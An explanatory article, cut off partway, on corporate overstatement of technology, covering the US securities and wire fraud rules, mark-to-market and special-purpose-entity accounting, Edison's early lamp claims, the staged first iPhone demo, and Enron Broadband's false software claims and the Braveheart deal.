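# How companies overstate their technology and hide its failures, from Enron and Theranos to AI

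## When an optimistic claim becomes fraud

"Fake it till you make it" is the practice of presenting a product or business as already working and hoping to make it work before anyone checks. Technology companies are especially prone to it because outsiders often can't tell from a good demonstration whether a machine works. The technical shortfall is the gap between what a company says its technology does and what it actually does. Some companies close that gap in time, and people later remember the early claim as vision, while others hide it. Two of the best-known cases are Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose founder was convicted by a jury in 2022 of defrauding investors. In *Theranos*, the lawyers Cohen, Koukios and Wong called the founder's trial "arguably a referendum" on "fake it till you make it".

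In the United States, lying to get an investor's money is usually a crime, but optimism and business failure are not. The hard cases fall in between, where a company has described what it hopes to achieve so often and in such detail that it starts to sound like something the company has already done.

### Why founders sell what they cannot yet show

A new company needs investors, engineers and customers before it has a product, so the founder has to persuade them to believe in something that doesn't exist yet. *The Ugly Unethical Underside of Silicon Valley* (Griffith, 2016) quotes Chris Bulger, an investment banker, who asked of such a founder, "Is that person lying when they turn out to be wrong?"

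Investors also have a financial reason to encourage big promises. A venture capital fund buys stakes in dozens of young companies and needs only one enormous success, so it loses little by urging all of them to promise something enormous. Dave McClure of the start-up fund 500 Startups told Griffith that misrepresentations did not always stop the fund from investing. Jakub Kostecki, who checks start-ups for investors, said that three-quarters of the 150 early-stage companies he had examined gave investors misleading or deliberately incomplete information. Some counted people on a free trial as customers. Kostecki sells these checks, and investors may well hire him when they already have doubts, so his figure is a poor guide to start-ups in general.

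*The Dark Side of Entrepreneurial Framing* (Garud, Snihur and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how an exaggeration grows into a large lie. Early on, a founder can be ambitious and vague, since nobody expects details. Once the company starts building, the results fall short of the story. At about the same time, its backers start asking for specifics in exchange for more support. The founder can admit the gap and perhaps lose them, or supply false specifics. If the gap persists, then to keep everyone's support the founder may promise something even harder, which widens the gap. *Crossing the line* (2023), a summary of the theory by the business school IESE, gives the example of the Fyre Festival, a luxury music event in the Bahamas. Employees said that its founder kept promising fancier accommodation while the team could not deliver the villas it had already sold.

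That account centres on the founder. *Dominant Deceptions*, a study that followed one promising venture over several years, found that the deception did not come from any one person. The founder spoke in broad visions, which the employees who had to run the operation turned into specific targets and metrics, some of them far out of reach. As pressure for progress grew inside and outside the company, employees began to say "we have" instead of "we will". Once the new wording was on the website and in the slides, colleagues kept repeating it. The study attributes this to faith in the founder's foresight, the vagueness of a new technology (a word like "working" can mean several things) and a belief that the mission justified it. In what looks like an earlier account of overlapping fieldwork, Cohen Mohliver, Karp and Zuzul had not set out to study deception, but they found founders, managers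 and employees deceiving outsiders and one another about the core of what their companies offered.

People also go along with the faking for simpler reasons. IESE notes that some employees fear making trouble, and some have put their savings or hopes into the company. Investors may encourage the faking, then blame only the founder when it comes out.

Weiss and Radoynovska (2026) studied deliberate deception in *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley*, using court records of founders charged with fraud between 2000 and 2023. These founders made their companies appear to be growing rapidly, and their deceptions became more elaborate as the business fell further behind expectations. Because everyone in that sample was prosecuted and *Dominant Deceptions* covers a single venture, neither study can be used to estimate how many founders fall equally far behind expectations and admit it.

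### What a court has to find

The central American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, titled *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers the purchase or sale of any security, such as a company's shares, and prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the rest misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, enforces the rule, and investors can also sue under it.

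Judges in California and other western states have model instructions for explaining this law to jurors, which come from the region's federal appeals court. An investor who sues must prove five things, according to the Ninth Circuit's *18.2 Securities—Rule 10b-5 Claim*:

- The defendant made an untrue statement of material fact, or a misleading omission, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
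- The defendant acted knowingly or recklessly.
- The defendant used the mail, the telephone, the internet or a stock exchange along the way.
- The investor justifiably relied on the statement or omission.
- The statement or omission caused the investor's loss.

The first item covers half-truths but not silence. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a "pure omission", where the speaker says nothing, does not break this part of the rule, according to the Ninth Circuit's *18.0 Introductory Comment*. A company can therefore keep quiet about a failed prototype, at least until it says something that the failure makes misleading. If it announces three successful tests and leaves out the forty that failed, it risks breaking the rule.

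A material misstatement is a false or misleading statement about a material fact. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality* requires jurors to judge this on the circumstances at the time of the statement, so a later breakthrough does not make an earlier misstatement immaterial. A reasonable investor also reads a claim together with the hedges and disclaimers around it.

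Prosecutors often charge founders with wire fraud as well, a federal crime that doesn't depend on a sale of securities. It requires a scheme to defraud and the use of an interstate wire communication, such as a phone call or an email. The statements must be capable of influencing someone to part with money or property, and the Ninth Circuit's *Model Jury Instructions* define the necessary intent as "to deceive and cheat". Until 2020, judges in the region could tell jurors that intent to "deceive or cheat" was enough, which would have covered a person who lied without wanting anything of value. The Ninth Circuit then ruled that the defendant must intend to use the deception to deprive the victim of money or property.

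That change is little help to a founder who lies while raising funds, because the investment is itself the money obtained by the lie. Sincerely hoping that the product would work by next year does not help much either, if the founder raised the money by saying that it already worked. A prosecutor must, however, prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, while an investor who sues need only show that the allegations are more likely true than not.

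### Praise, forecasts and present facts

Companies can make many claims that turn out to be wrong without committing fraud. Puffery, for example, is not fraud because it is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "world-class", "revolutionary" or "a great team". Courts can interpret the category broadly. In a 2024 case that the Ninth Circuit cites, judges classed a drug company's statements about a promising cure for COVID-19 as enthusiasm and corporate optimism. Upbeat language loses this protection when it includes a misleading, concrete description of the past or present.

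A forecast can be a misrepresentation if what it implies about the present is false, but not merely because it fails. Under the Ninth Circuit's *18.4 Securities—Forward-Looking Statements*, a forecast can be the basis for a fraud claim if the speaker did not believe it, had no reasonable basis for it, or knew of undisclosed facts that seriously undermined it. A 1995 statute gives companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange a further "safe harbour". It protects a forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings or if the speaker did not actually know it was false or misleading. It does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public or statements in audited accounts.

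An invented company illustrates the difference between optimism and fraud. It sells insurers a service that reads handwritten claim forms. Its software can read one form in ten, and forty clerks in a back office type up the rest. The founder is raising money from investors, who care a great deal about how much of the work the software does, because clerks cost more.

A founder who tells investors "We will automate this" is making a forecast. It isn't fraud if the engineers think they can do it in two years and the founder believes them, even if they never manage it. But it could support a fraud claim if the chief engineer had written a week earlier that the approach cannot work, and the founder kept that memo from investors.

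"We are automating this" is harder to judge because it describes both a plan and current progress. It is true if engineers are working on the software and it handles a growing share of the forms, but false if the founder has already cancelled the project. Between those cases, the meaning depends on context. If the claim appears on a slide headed "Our technology today", next to a profit margin that only software could produce, an investor might fairly take it to mean that most of the job is done.

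Even if the founder is confident that the process will be automated next year, "This is automated" describes the present, and it is false for the nine forms in ten that clerks handle. The founder knows about the clerks, and investors would care.

Suppose the founder then adds in small print, "Our software may sometimes need human help." This warning presents human help as a possibility when the software already needs it all day long. The Ninth Circuit held in 2026 that a warning about a future risk implies that the risk has not yet happened, so the warning is false if it has.

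### Who checks a listed company, and who checks a private one

These rules cover a three-person start-up as fully as a giant on the stock exchange. What differs is the chance that anybody notices.

A listed company must publish regular reports, with annual accounts that an outside auditor has examined. Analysts at banks and investment firms read those reports and question the managers. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less, so they have a reason to dig further for hidden problems that could lower the price. Investors who lose money can sue together as a class, because courts presume that anyone who relied on the market price also relied on the company's public statements.

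Private companies lack most of these checks. They have no daily share price, so short sellers have no practical way to bet against them. They don't have to publish their accounts, and a sought-after start-up can refuse to show them even to its own investors. Griffith cites reports that wealthy buyers in one funding round for Uber, the ride-hailing company, got no financial information beyond a list of risks. Class actions rarely work either. Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Venture Fraud* that without an efficient market price, each investor must prove individually that they relied on the false statement. Private firms accounted for fewer than 3% of the class actions the researchers collected.

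That leaves the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Early investors often get seats on it. Donald Palmer and Tim Weiss, whose research is presented in UC Davis' *The Dark Side of Startups*, point out that these investors may be friends of the founder, may not understand the technology, and have a financial interest in the company's story. Their power has also shrunk. The share of start-ups in which venture investors controlled the board after the second funding round fell from 60% in 2003 to 25% in 2013, according to earlier research that Dyck and colleagues cite.

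The same study covers 614 American start-ups with venture funding that faced fraud allegations. It finds fraud 88% more likely where founders controlled the board than where investors controlled or shared it. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same company at different times, which makes it harder to attribute solely to some founders being dishonest. However, the sample counts allegations, including some that courts dismissed, and founders may gain control in the same boom years when investors are careless in other ways. The accused founders went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had never been accused.

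### Two accounting tools

Audited accounts are the strongest item on the listed company's side, but they contain estimates too. Mark-to-market accounting means recording an asset or contract at its estimated present value. A share that cost $40 and now trades at $60 is simply recorded at $60. A long contract is harder to value. Suppose a company signs a ten-year deal to supply gas and expects to make $2 million a year from it. Ordinary accounting would show about $2 million of profit each year. Under mark-to-market, the company adds up all ten years, discounts the later ones because money in the future is worth less than money now (here by 10% a year), and books about $12.3 million at once. The cash still arrives at $2 million a year. If nobody trades gas for delivery ten years ahead, the company has to estimate the prices itself, and small changes in its assumptions can greatly change the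 result. Adding $1 million to the yearly costs, for example, halves the value of the deal. In effect, the company records profit it expects to make as profit it has already made. That can be perfectly legal, but the accounts are honest only if the estimate is.

A special purpose entity (SPE) is a legally separate company that a sponsor sets up for one transaction. Suppose a firm with $100 million of debt wants a power plant that costs $50 million. It could borrow the whole sum and report $150 million of debt. Or it could set up an SPE to own the plant, funded by $5 million from an outside investor and a $45 million bank loan. If the outside investor has real control and could lose real money, accounting rules may let the firm leave the loan off its balance sheet and still report $100 million. Firms have good reasons to do this, since a bank can then lend against one plant without taking on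 the risks of the whole firm. But the balance sheet misleads shareholders if the firm has promised, without telling them, to repay the bank if the plant fails. It shows $100 million of debt when the firm could end up owing $145 million.

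## Edison's electric lamp and the first iPhone, early claims that came true

The best defence of faking it is that celebrated inventors did it too, and that only luck separates them from frauds. Thomas Edison told a newspaper in September 1878 that he had solved the problem of electric light, more than a year before he had a lamp that lasted. Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone in January 2007 with prototypes that kept crashing. Both products eventually arrived. Theranos named its blood analyser the Edison, and a columnist at UnHerd paraphrased the defence of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, as the claim that she, like Jobs, was simply showing investors the future.

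### What Edison said he had

Electric light already existed in 1878, but it was far too bright for a living room. Arc lamps made light with a continuous spark between two pieces of carbon. They were about as bright as 4,000 candles, while a gas lamp gave the light of ten or twenty. Inventors wanted to "subdivide" the light into many small lamps. They knew that a thin piece of metal or carbon would glow gently if a current heated it, but for decades every material they tried had melted or burned up.

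Edison was 31 and already famous for the phonograph. On 8 September, according to Time, he visited the workshop of William Wallace, who made arc lights in Connecticut. Edison went home and tried platinum wire with a regulator, a switch that cut the current just before the wire melted. On 13 September he announced "a big bonanza" in a telegram to Wallace. Three days later the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel* quoted him as saying "I have it now!" He said he could run ten thousand lights from one machine and would show them to the public "in a few weeks", or as soon as he had protected the process. He also planned to light all of lower Manhattan, and gas company shares fell.

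The laboratory's records show that the lamp was much less finished. *New Light on Edison's Light*, a history in Invention & Technology based on those records, reports that in every version that autumn, the lamp flickered intolerably, the platinum melted or broke, or the light was too faint.

Edison may well have believed his own announcement. On 22 September he used the same word, "bonanza", in a telegram to Theodore Puskas, an associate who helped pay for his patents, and asked about patenting the light in Europe. He had little reason to deceive Puskas or to pay for patents on a lamp he thought would fail. He seems to have thought the regulator only needed adjusting.

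In November 1878, Edison gave reporters short private showings of his lamp and ushered them out before the bulb could burn out, according to Tara Isabella Burton's *How Thomas Edison Tricked the Press* in Smithsonian magazine. He told one of them that the bulb would last "forever, almost". Lewis's *The Messy Reality Behind Thomas Edison’s ‘Genius’* reports that when progress stalled, he cancelled a planned demonstration and closed the laboratory to visitors. In January 1879, Edwin Fox, an admiring reporter at the New York Herald, received eight shares in Edison's new company as a gift.

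In October 1878 the Sun printed a reader's letter questioning Edison's claims. Some experts dismissed his goal altogether. *Edison Lamp and Lighting System* quotes one who called subdividing the light "an absolute ignis fatuus" (a will-o'-the-wisp), and mentions a London book which argued that people like Edison had forgotten the conservation of energy. Those experts were wrong about what was possible, but anyone who doubted that Edison had already done it was right.

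### What his backers knew, and what they paid for

Edison's investors were much better informed than his newspaper readers. On 3 October 1878, Edison wrote to his lawyer, Grosvenor Lowrey, that all he wanted was "funds to push the light rapidly". The Edison Electric Light Company was formed on 16 October. Its founders included the president of the telegraph company Western Union, a partner in J. P. Morgan's bank and a representative of William Vanderbilt, who had invested heavily in gas. The company provided $130,000 for research over two and a half years, according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers project at Rutgers University.

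At first these men also preferred to wait until the light was fit to be seen, as Lowrey told Edison on 5 October. But they kept coming back, and by November some of them could see how much Edison did not know about electric lighting. They pressed him to hire Francis Upton, a physicist trained at Princeton.

In January 1879, news of the platinum lamp's troubles reached Morgan's office. Lowrey wrote to Edison that the partners had jokingly asked him whether he knew anyone who wanted to buy their stock, then told him they had heard that Edison had been forced to give up platinum. Morgan and the others said they were ready to go on. Lowrey asked Edison to "give confidence for confidence" and tell them freely about his difficulties, which suggests that Edison had not always done so. Lowrey also thought Edison's side had confided in the public too early.

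The partners' joke points to a weakness in this arrangement. If they had sold their shares that week to someone who had read only the Sun, the buyer would have paid for shares in a lamp that the sellers knew was in trouble.

They stayed, and their money paid for a large machine shop, generators and more staff, which let Edison do research on a scale he could not otherwise have managed. Paul Israel, who directs the Edison Papers, writes in Constituting America's *November 4, 1879* that Edison found platinum seemed to absorb gas as it heated, which weakened it. Edison therefore put the wire in a vacuum and hired a German glassblower to help improve the pumps. He had also realised that he needed lamps with high electrical resistance, which would let him deliver the same power at a higher voltage and a lower current, through thinner and cheaper copper wires, but platinum was expensive and its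 resistance was too low. Carbon was cheap, had plenty of resistance, and no longer burned up in the improved vacuum.

When Edison's investors insisted on inspecting the work in mid-1879, the best lamps his staff could show them lasted a few hours. On the night of 21–22 October a carbonised cotton thread glowed for fourteen and a half hours. Invention & Technology found no sign in the laboratory's records of a lamp that glowed for more than forty hours, though Lewis repeats the popular story that this one did.

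The lamp that Edison announced in September 1878 never worked. A year later, with the money that followed the announcement, he invented one that did. It used carbon in place of the platinum wire and needed no regulator. His original plan for the system around the lamp held up better. He had told the Sun about a central station in lower Manhattan, underground wires and a meter in each house. His first permanent station in the city opened downtown on 4 September 1882.

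Edison also treated sceptics differently once he had a lamp that lasted. In December 1879 he showed the system privately to his backers, and then Fox, the reporter who had been given shares, published a full account in the Herald. In its headlines of 27 December, reproduced in Rare Newspapers' *Thomas Edison defends his electric light*, the Sun announced that all electricians were invited to the laboratory, promised Edison's written replies to a critic, Professor Morton, and reported a visit from the heads of gas companies. On New Year's Eve hundreds of people came through a winter storm to see the lights. By Israel's account, it took another year to produce a lamp fit for sale.

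### The iPhone's golden path

Jobs had a product much closer to completion. On 9 January 2007 he spent about ninety minutes on stage in San Francisco playing music, making calls and browsing the web on a phone that few people had seen. Apple (2007) promised in a press release that day to start selling it in the United States in June, for $499 or $599.

Macmillan's *The Moon Mission*, a chapter from Fred Vogelstein's book *Dogfight*, describes the preparations for the first iPhone's stage presentation. It relies heavily on what Andy Grignon, the senior engineer for the phone's radios, remembered years later. Only about a hundred iPhones existed, some with scuffed screens or visible gaps at the edges, and Apple had not yet set up a production line. After five days of rehearsals the phones were still dropping calls, freezing and shutting down. They could play part of a song or video but crashed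 before the end. A user could send an email and then browse the web, but browsing first caused trouble.

By trial and error, the engineers worked out what they called "the golden path", a fixed set of tasks in a fixed order that made the phone look as if it worked. They backed it up with several tricks:

- They soldered antenna wires to the phones to shorten the distance the Wi-Fi signal had to travel, and used Japanese frequencies so that the audience could not interfere.
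- AT&T, the exclusive American carrier, brought in a portable cell tower.
- The engineers programmed the screen to show five bars of signal whatever the real strength, in case the radio crashed and restarted.
- Jobs kept several phones on stage and switched when one ran out of memory.

Jobs told the audience that he was using "some special" iPhones, according to the transcript in The Next Web's *The original iPhone announcement annotated* (2015). He was explaining an extra circuit board that sent the picture to the big screen, and he did not mention the signal bars or the crashes. Apple let nobody in the audience or the press handle a phone afterwards because, Grignon said, anyone who held one would have seen that it was unfinished.

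Jobs had reasons to go ahead anyway. AT&T could have walked away from its deal if the launch was late, and Apple had little else new to show. His engineers then fixed enough of the faults in under six months. Apple announced in *iPhone Delivers Up to Eight Hours of Talk Time* (2007) that the battery would last longer than the company had estimated in January and that the phone would have a glass screen instead of a plastic one. Apple had promised a June release, and the phone went on sale on 29 June.

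### Whether only luck separates them from the frauds

The usual reply to the luck defence is that Holmes claimed to have the technology already. *Elizabeth Holmes Going to Prison* makes this reply, while admitting that start-ups seeking money often fall on a continuum. The reply doesn't distinguish Holmes from Edison, because his "I have it now" was also a false claim about the present. The iPhone does better on this test, since it really could make calls and play music, if only for a while, and the June sale date was a forecast. But the five bars of signal it showed were false and meant to hide a crash.

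A more useful test is whether backers can see how the technology is performing. Edison's investors knew by January 1879 that platinum was failing, and they chose to keep funding him. An investor's blog post, *Fake It Til You Make It* (2022), distinguishes outright fraud, hustle as an attitude, and venture investors' support for unproven technology. From that January, Edison's backers fit the third category. If carbon had failed too, they would have lost their money on a risk they understood. The money they committed in October 1878 is harder to defend, since they had little to go on except his confidence and record.

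Apple funded the iPhone's development itself, and one senior executive put the cost at more than $150 million. AT&T's top mobile executives had seen a limited demonstration a few days before the show, but Apple's outside shareholders saw only the performance on stage. If the phone had never become reliable, anyone who bought shares that afternoon could fairly have complained about the staging. It is much less clear that a court would have called it a material misstatement, because Apple had working prototypes and a real programme to finish them.

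Both companies also kept the unfinished product away from customers. Edison's customers never used his platinum lamps, and Apple's engineers dealt with the iPhone's worst faults before customers received it. Most of the losses from a failure would have fallen on the companies, their partners and their investors. But people who sold gas shares in a panic in 1878 lost money because of a lamp that did not work, and they did not get it back when the lamp later succeeded. A faulty blood test is different because a patient may act on a wrong result before anyone discovers the fault.

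Luck therefore explains some of the difference in reputation. Edison knew that "forever, almost" was false when he said it, and people would remember it as a lie if he had not found a good filament a year later. But his backers had access to the laboratory and the bad lamps stayed out of people's homes, and neither was a matter of luck.

### Why famous successes cannot show the odds

Even if Edison and Jobs did nothing wrong, their success would not show that faking it is a good bet. People chose these examples because the claims came true, and judging a gamble only by its winners is survivorship bias.

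Suppose a hundred founders each present a broken product as finished. Five of them get it working and become famous, five end up in court, and ninety run out of money and close without much notice. Someone who reads the news hears about only the first ten and sees that half succeeded, when the true figure is one in twenty. To learn whether faking helped, one would also have to compare these founders with a similar group who admitted that their products did not work yet. If five in a hundred of that group also succeeded, faking did not improve the odds.

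Nobody has that comparison for the electric lamp, but Edison was one of many people who tried to develop one. Israel notes that researchers had been working on the problem for forty years, and that many had built lamps good enough for a laboratory or a short demonstration. Hardly anyone uses their stories to teach lessons about bold promises.

Edison and Jobs also had mixed records. Edison later spent years on an ore-milling project that, according to Lewis, produced nothing of worth. In September 2005, sixteen months before the iPhone, Jobs unveiled the Rokr, a music phone made with Motorola. Macmillan's chapter calls it an embarrassment because it could not download music over the air, which was supposed to be its main selling point.

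Edison may not have needed the exaggeration. His announcement drew attention, and the company was formed within five weeks. But the investors connected with Western Union already thought highly of him as an inventor, and they might have paid for the research even if he had said the lamp did not work yet.

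## Enron's broadband network, announced before it worked

In April 1999 Enron announced that it had an "intelligent" data network, tested and open for business. It had the fibre but not the software that would make the network intelligent, and its engineers never finished writing that software. Enron's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, so anyone who believed the announcement could buy them that day, and the executives in charge of the network could sell theirs. Edison's early backers, by contrast, were a small group who could write to the laboratory and ask what was going wrong.

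Enron was a Houston energy company that had shifted from producing gas and power to trading them. In 1997 it bought an Oregon power utility, along with the utility's small telecoms firm. That firm became Enron Communications, which Enron renamed Enron Broadband Services (EBS) in January 2000.

### Why trading bandwidth needed new software

Enron at first expected to sell the telecoms firm. For *The unmaking of Enron Broadband*, Moss interviewed more than a dozen former staff and contractors, including Stan Hanks, who became the unit's chief technology officer. Hanks had heard how much Enron's traders earned from energy and thought they could trade bandwidth, a network's carrying capacity, the same way. Hanks said Enron invested $2 billion.

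Customers at the time paid for large blocks of capacity whether they used them or not. Enron wanted to let a company buy, say, 45 megabits a second for the next five hours at the market price. It announced the plan on 20 May 1999 and promised that deals which used to take months would "literally take seconds" (CNN, 1999). It gave no opening date. According to InternetNews' *Enron plans bandwidth market*, Enron was still building the network, which it had called ready a month earlier.

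Data is harder to trade than gas. A gas trader can rely on a meter at the end of the pipe, and one delivery is much like another. The internet doesn't guarantee when each packet will arrive, which hardly matters for an email but can ruin a film. Enron therefore needed software that could measure how much each customer used, guarantee different levels of quality at different prices, and reserve capacity for a set time.

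Enron hoped to build this on InterAgent, a messaging program it had acquired in 1998 by buying Rex Shelby's software company. Shelby became the unit's head of engineering. The finished program, which Enron later named the Broadband Operating System (BOS), would run inside the network's routers and servers and control them all. Without it, Enron would be one more company with a lot of fibre, competing with Qwest, Level 3 and others that were laying their own.

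### What the engineers had

The SEC sued seven of the unit's executives in 2003, and its *First Amended Complaint* gives the most detailed account of the technical shortfall. The complaint presents only the SEC's side of the case. Some defendants later admitted parts of it, juries acquitted others, and some of its claims remain allegations.

Enron's press release of 19 April 1999 described the network as "Lit, Tested and Ready". It placed an InterAgent control layer on every server and promised "usage-based metering and billing", along with levels of quality that customers could choose. According to the engineers whom the SEC cited, InterAgent could not do what Enron claimed, and the products were in this state:

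- Media Cast, which streamed video to desktop computers, worked, but it ran on off-the-shelf software and not on InterAgent.
- Media Transport, for sending large video files at guaranteed quality, did not work and never went on sale.
- Video conferencing was in early development in November 1999, when the unit's chief executive, Joseph Hirko, announced that EBS was already transmitting it with high quality. Enron eventually abandoned it.

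Enron had been open about where Media Cast's software came from. Afzali (1999), in *Enron, Real Plan Broadband Streaming Service*, reported that the service would use RealNetworks' technology. Enron Communications' 1999 sales slides, which Streaming Media Blog put online in 2025, show RealNetworks' servers and player along the route to the customer. But the same slides list "application metering" as a benefit of InterAgent, and a customer who saw smooth video could easily have credited InterAgent instead of RealNetworks' software.

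Shawna Meyer, a former director of product engineering, was the first prosecution witness when five of the executives went on trial in 2005. She testified that InterAgent was not embedded in the network and that staff called it "the secret sauce or pixie dust", according to *Witness*, NBC News Clone's copy of a news report from the trial. Defence lawyers pointed out that Meyer had praised the network in a company video. She answered that the video was about Media Cast, and that criticising the company would have been unwise for someone who wanted to keep working there.

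Some engineers still defend the network. Daryl Dunbar, the former head of engineering, told Moss that "Broadband worked", and parts of it did. It streamed the 1999 Country Music Awards and later Wimbledon, with 200,000 video streams to viewers in 99 countries, according to InternetNews' *Enron Takes Its Broadband Services to Europe*. These broadcasts don't show that the BOS existed, because Media Cast did not need it. Dayne Relihan, an engineering manager in the Denver office, thought the BOS could never have worked as Enron described it, because controlling traffic from end to end would have required access to the management systems of every other service provider in the country.

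Even a visitor who came to inspect the technology could miss the problem. In December 1999 Enron was courting NBC Internet, a web company, and flew that company's technology chief around the country on a private jet. Norton (2005), in *The Time I Flew on the Enron Jet*, describes a room in Los Angeles with two enormous switches that had cost $3 million each. One cable ran into them, and the other 511 ports were empty. In Houston an engineer played *The Matrix* from another server in the same building and flooded the connection with dummy traffic until the picture blurred. The picture cleared when the engineer switched on the quality software. Norton asked when the technology would be ready, and the engineer replied, "It's ready now."

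Norton had about five minutes for questions and knew that such a demonstration was easy to fake. This one may not have been faked, since Meyer, who was there, testified that it showed InterAgent repairing a distorted picture. But Meyer also testified that the software was not running across Enron's network, although Shelby told the visitors it was. John Bloomer, an Enron vice-president who had guided the tour, testified that the software was then at least a year from working and that he had warned executives about its shortcomings. Norton bought Enron shares soon after the trip.

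### The analyst conference of January 2000

Enron's managers decided to feature broadband at the company's annual conference for stock analysts on 20 January 2000. According to the SEC, Hirko, Shelby, co-chairman Kenneth Rice and the strategist Scott Yeager began meeting weekly in late November to prepare. At a meeting on 8 December, participants discussed the fact that the BOS would not be able to choose routes, reconfigure the network or reserve bandwidth until mid-2000. In January the engineers were still writing specifications for what the program should do.

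Early drafts of the slides described the BOS and related software as under development, with dates as late as the third quarter of 2003. The SEC alleges that successive edits removed all such language before the conference. If so, the drafts are more damaging than the final slides, because a presenter might show a false slide out of ignorance, but it is hard to delete a date more than three years away without noticing it.

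On the day, Hirko asked whether the software was a "pipedream" or something Enron might manage in the next five years, and answered, "No, this is something that exists today." Shelby said in a video that the BOS chose the best path for data and adjusted equipment in real time. Shelby also claimed that the control layer was already inside the networks of customers and other telecoms companies. These were statements about the present, so the legal protection for honest forecasts would not have covered them.

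At least one trade journalist described the software more accurately. Henderson (2000), in *Enron Advances Real-Time Bandwidth Trading with Sun Microsystems Deal*, wrote on 1 February that the BOS "is being developed". By then the market had reacted. According to the SEC, Enron's shares closed at $53 the day before the conference, $67 on the day and $72 the day after, while daily trading rose from 2.8 million shares to 13.5 million. It isn't certain that the false claims about the software caused all of this. Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, also introduced broadband as one of the company's core businesses on the day of the conference, and in early 2000 investors were paying high prices for almost anything connected with the internet.

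The executives sold large amounts of Enron stock between 1999 and 2001. SEC (2003) put the unlawful profits at $53.0 million for Hirko, $40.3 million for Rice, $35.1 million for Yeager, $17.5 million for Shelby and $9.0 million for Kevin Hannon, who became chief operating officer in February 2000. These figures are disputable. Prosecutors later gave almost the same sum for Shelby as his total proceeds, not his profit, and the Supreme Court, in its opinion in Yeager's case (on FindLaw), put his profit at $19 million on sales of $54 million. The courts eventually cleared Yeager of every charge.

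The SEC alleges that less than two weeks after the conference, the same executives discussed serious problems with the software at a retreat in Arizona, and that in March they heard the first version would not be ready before 30 September. Enron nevertheless kept announcing the BOS as a working product, and the evidence for this is stronger because it includes a guilty plea. The Department of Justice's *Former Enron Broadband Co-Chief Executive Officer Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud* (2008) reports that Hirko admitted approving a May 2000 press release which stated that the BOS "allows application developers to dynamically provision bandwidth on demand". He also admitted knowing that the BOS was under development throughout his time at Enron and was never embedded in the network.

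Hirko left in mid-2000. His lawyers argued that Enron had pushed him out because he resisted its demand for instant success. Rice took over as chief executive and told the January 2001 analyst conference that the software was "up and running". He later admitted that it had not got past internal development, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Enron Broadband Chief Executive Officer Kenneth Rice Sentenced on Securities Fraud* (2007).

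The SEC also alleges that an employee valued the unit's content business at $8 billion before that second conference. Rice refused to present anything below the previous year's $18 billion, and the revised estimate was $21 billion.

### Why Enron needed the profit early

Without special software, Enron's network had no obvious selling point. eWeek's *Enron Exits Content Delivery* reported that Enron Broadband Services launched its services with one customer of record, a streaming start-up called CountryCool. Enron had told analysts the unit would lose $60 million in 2000, but by autumn it was heading for a much bigger loss.

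Missing the target would have been awkward for any company, but it was worse for Enron because it used mark-to-market accounting, which books a contract's expected profit at the start. Suppose a company signs one contract a year like the ten-year gas deal described earlier. Under ordinary accounting, its annual profit rises from $2 million to $4 million to $6 million over the first three years. Under mark-to-market, it stays at roughly $12.3 million because the company has already booked nearly all the profit from its older contracts. To grow by 15% a year, the company needs new deals worth $14.1 million in the second year and $16.3 million in the third, or more optimistic estimates for its existing deals.

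Enron promised investors steady growth. "Part of the way we marketed our shares was to make our earnings reliable," Rice testified in 2005, according to Electricity Forum's *Ex-Exec*. He told the jury how EBS had got through the year. In the second quarter, it sold unused fibre to LJM, a partnership set up by Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow. In the third, a lucky investment brought in more than $150 million. In the fourth, it relied on a contract with Blockbuster, the video rental chain.

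### Project Braveheart, step by step

EBS and Blockbuster signed a 20-year exclusive contract in April 2000 to stream films to people's homes. Blockbuster would get the rights from the studios, while EBS would deliver the films and bill the customers. According to the SEC, EBS lacked the technology to do this, and Blockbuster lacked the digital rights to new films and had warned that getting them could take years. The service reached about a thousand users in four pilot areas, and Moss reports that only a handful paid.

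EBS turned this contract into immediate profit through a transaction with the code name Braveheart. The Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Enron Broadband Executive Kevin Howard on Conspiracy, Wire Fraud* (2006) and the SEC's complaint describe the same basic structure:

1. EBS estimated how much it would earn from the Blockbuster contract over the years ahead.
2. It formed a joint venture with nCube, a small video technology company, and Thunderbird, an investment fund that Enron controlled. It then assigned the contract to the joint venture.
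3. It sold part of its stake in the joint venture to an investment trust that the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) had created and funded. The price depended on the estimate in the first step.
4. It recorded the money as earnings, $53 million in the last quarter of 2000 and $58 million in the first quarter of 2001.

Here is an example, with invented figures, of how the estimate became profit. Suppose EBS expects nothing from the films for three years, then $25 million a year for the remaining seventeen. The total is $425 million, which is worth about $151 million today when discounted at 10% a year. A 35% stake would then sell for about $53 million. The table shows how much that price depends on guesses about a service that has barely begun.

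| Assumption about the film service | Present value of the contract | Price of a 35% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Income starts in year 4 | $151 million | $53 million |
| Income starts in year 7 | $104 million | $36 million |
| Income starts in year 4, but is half as large | $75 million | $26 million |
| Blockbuster leaves before any income arrives | $0 | $0 |

Under ordinary accounting, EBS would have recorded income as customers paid for films, and in 2000 they paid almost nothing. The $53 million from Braveheart allowed EBS to report a loss of $60 million for the year, exactly on target, instead of about $113 million.

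### The promises that made it a sham

Selling future income is legal, even if the buyer overpays. But Enron could treat the money as earnings only if it had passed the risk to somebody else, which meant that EBS must not control the joint venture and the outside investors had to be able to lose their money. CIBC's share of the risk was small to begin with, since it put up only 3% of the trust's funding as equity, or about $3.3 million of the $111 million. If Enron had privately promised to cover any loss, the $111 million was much closer to a loan.

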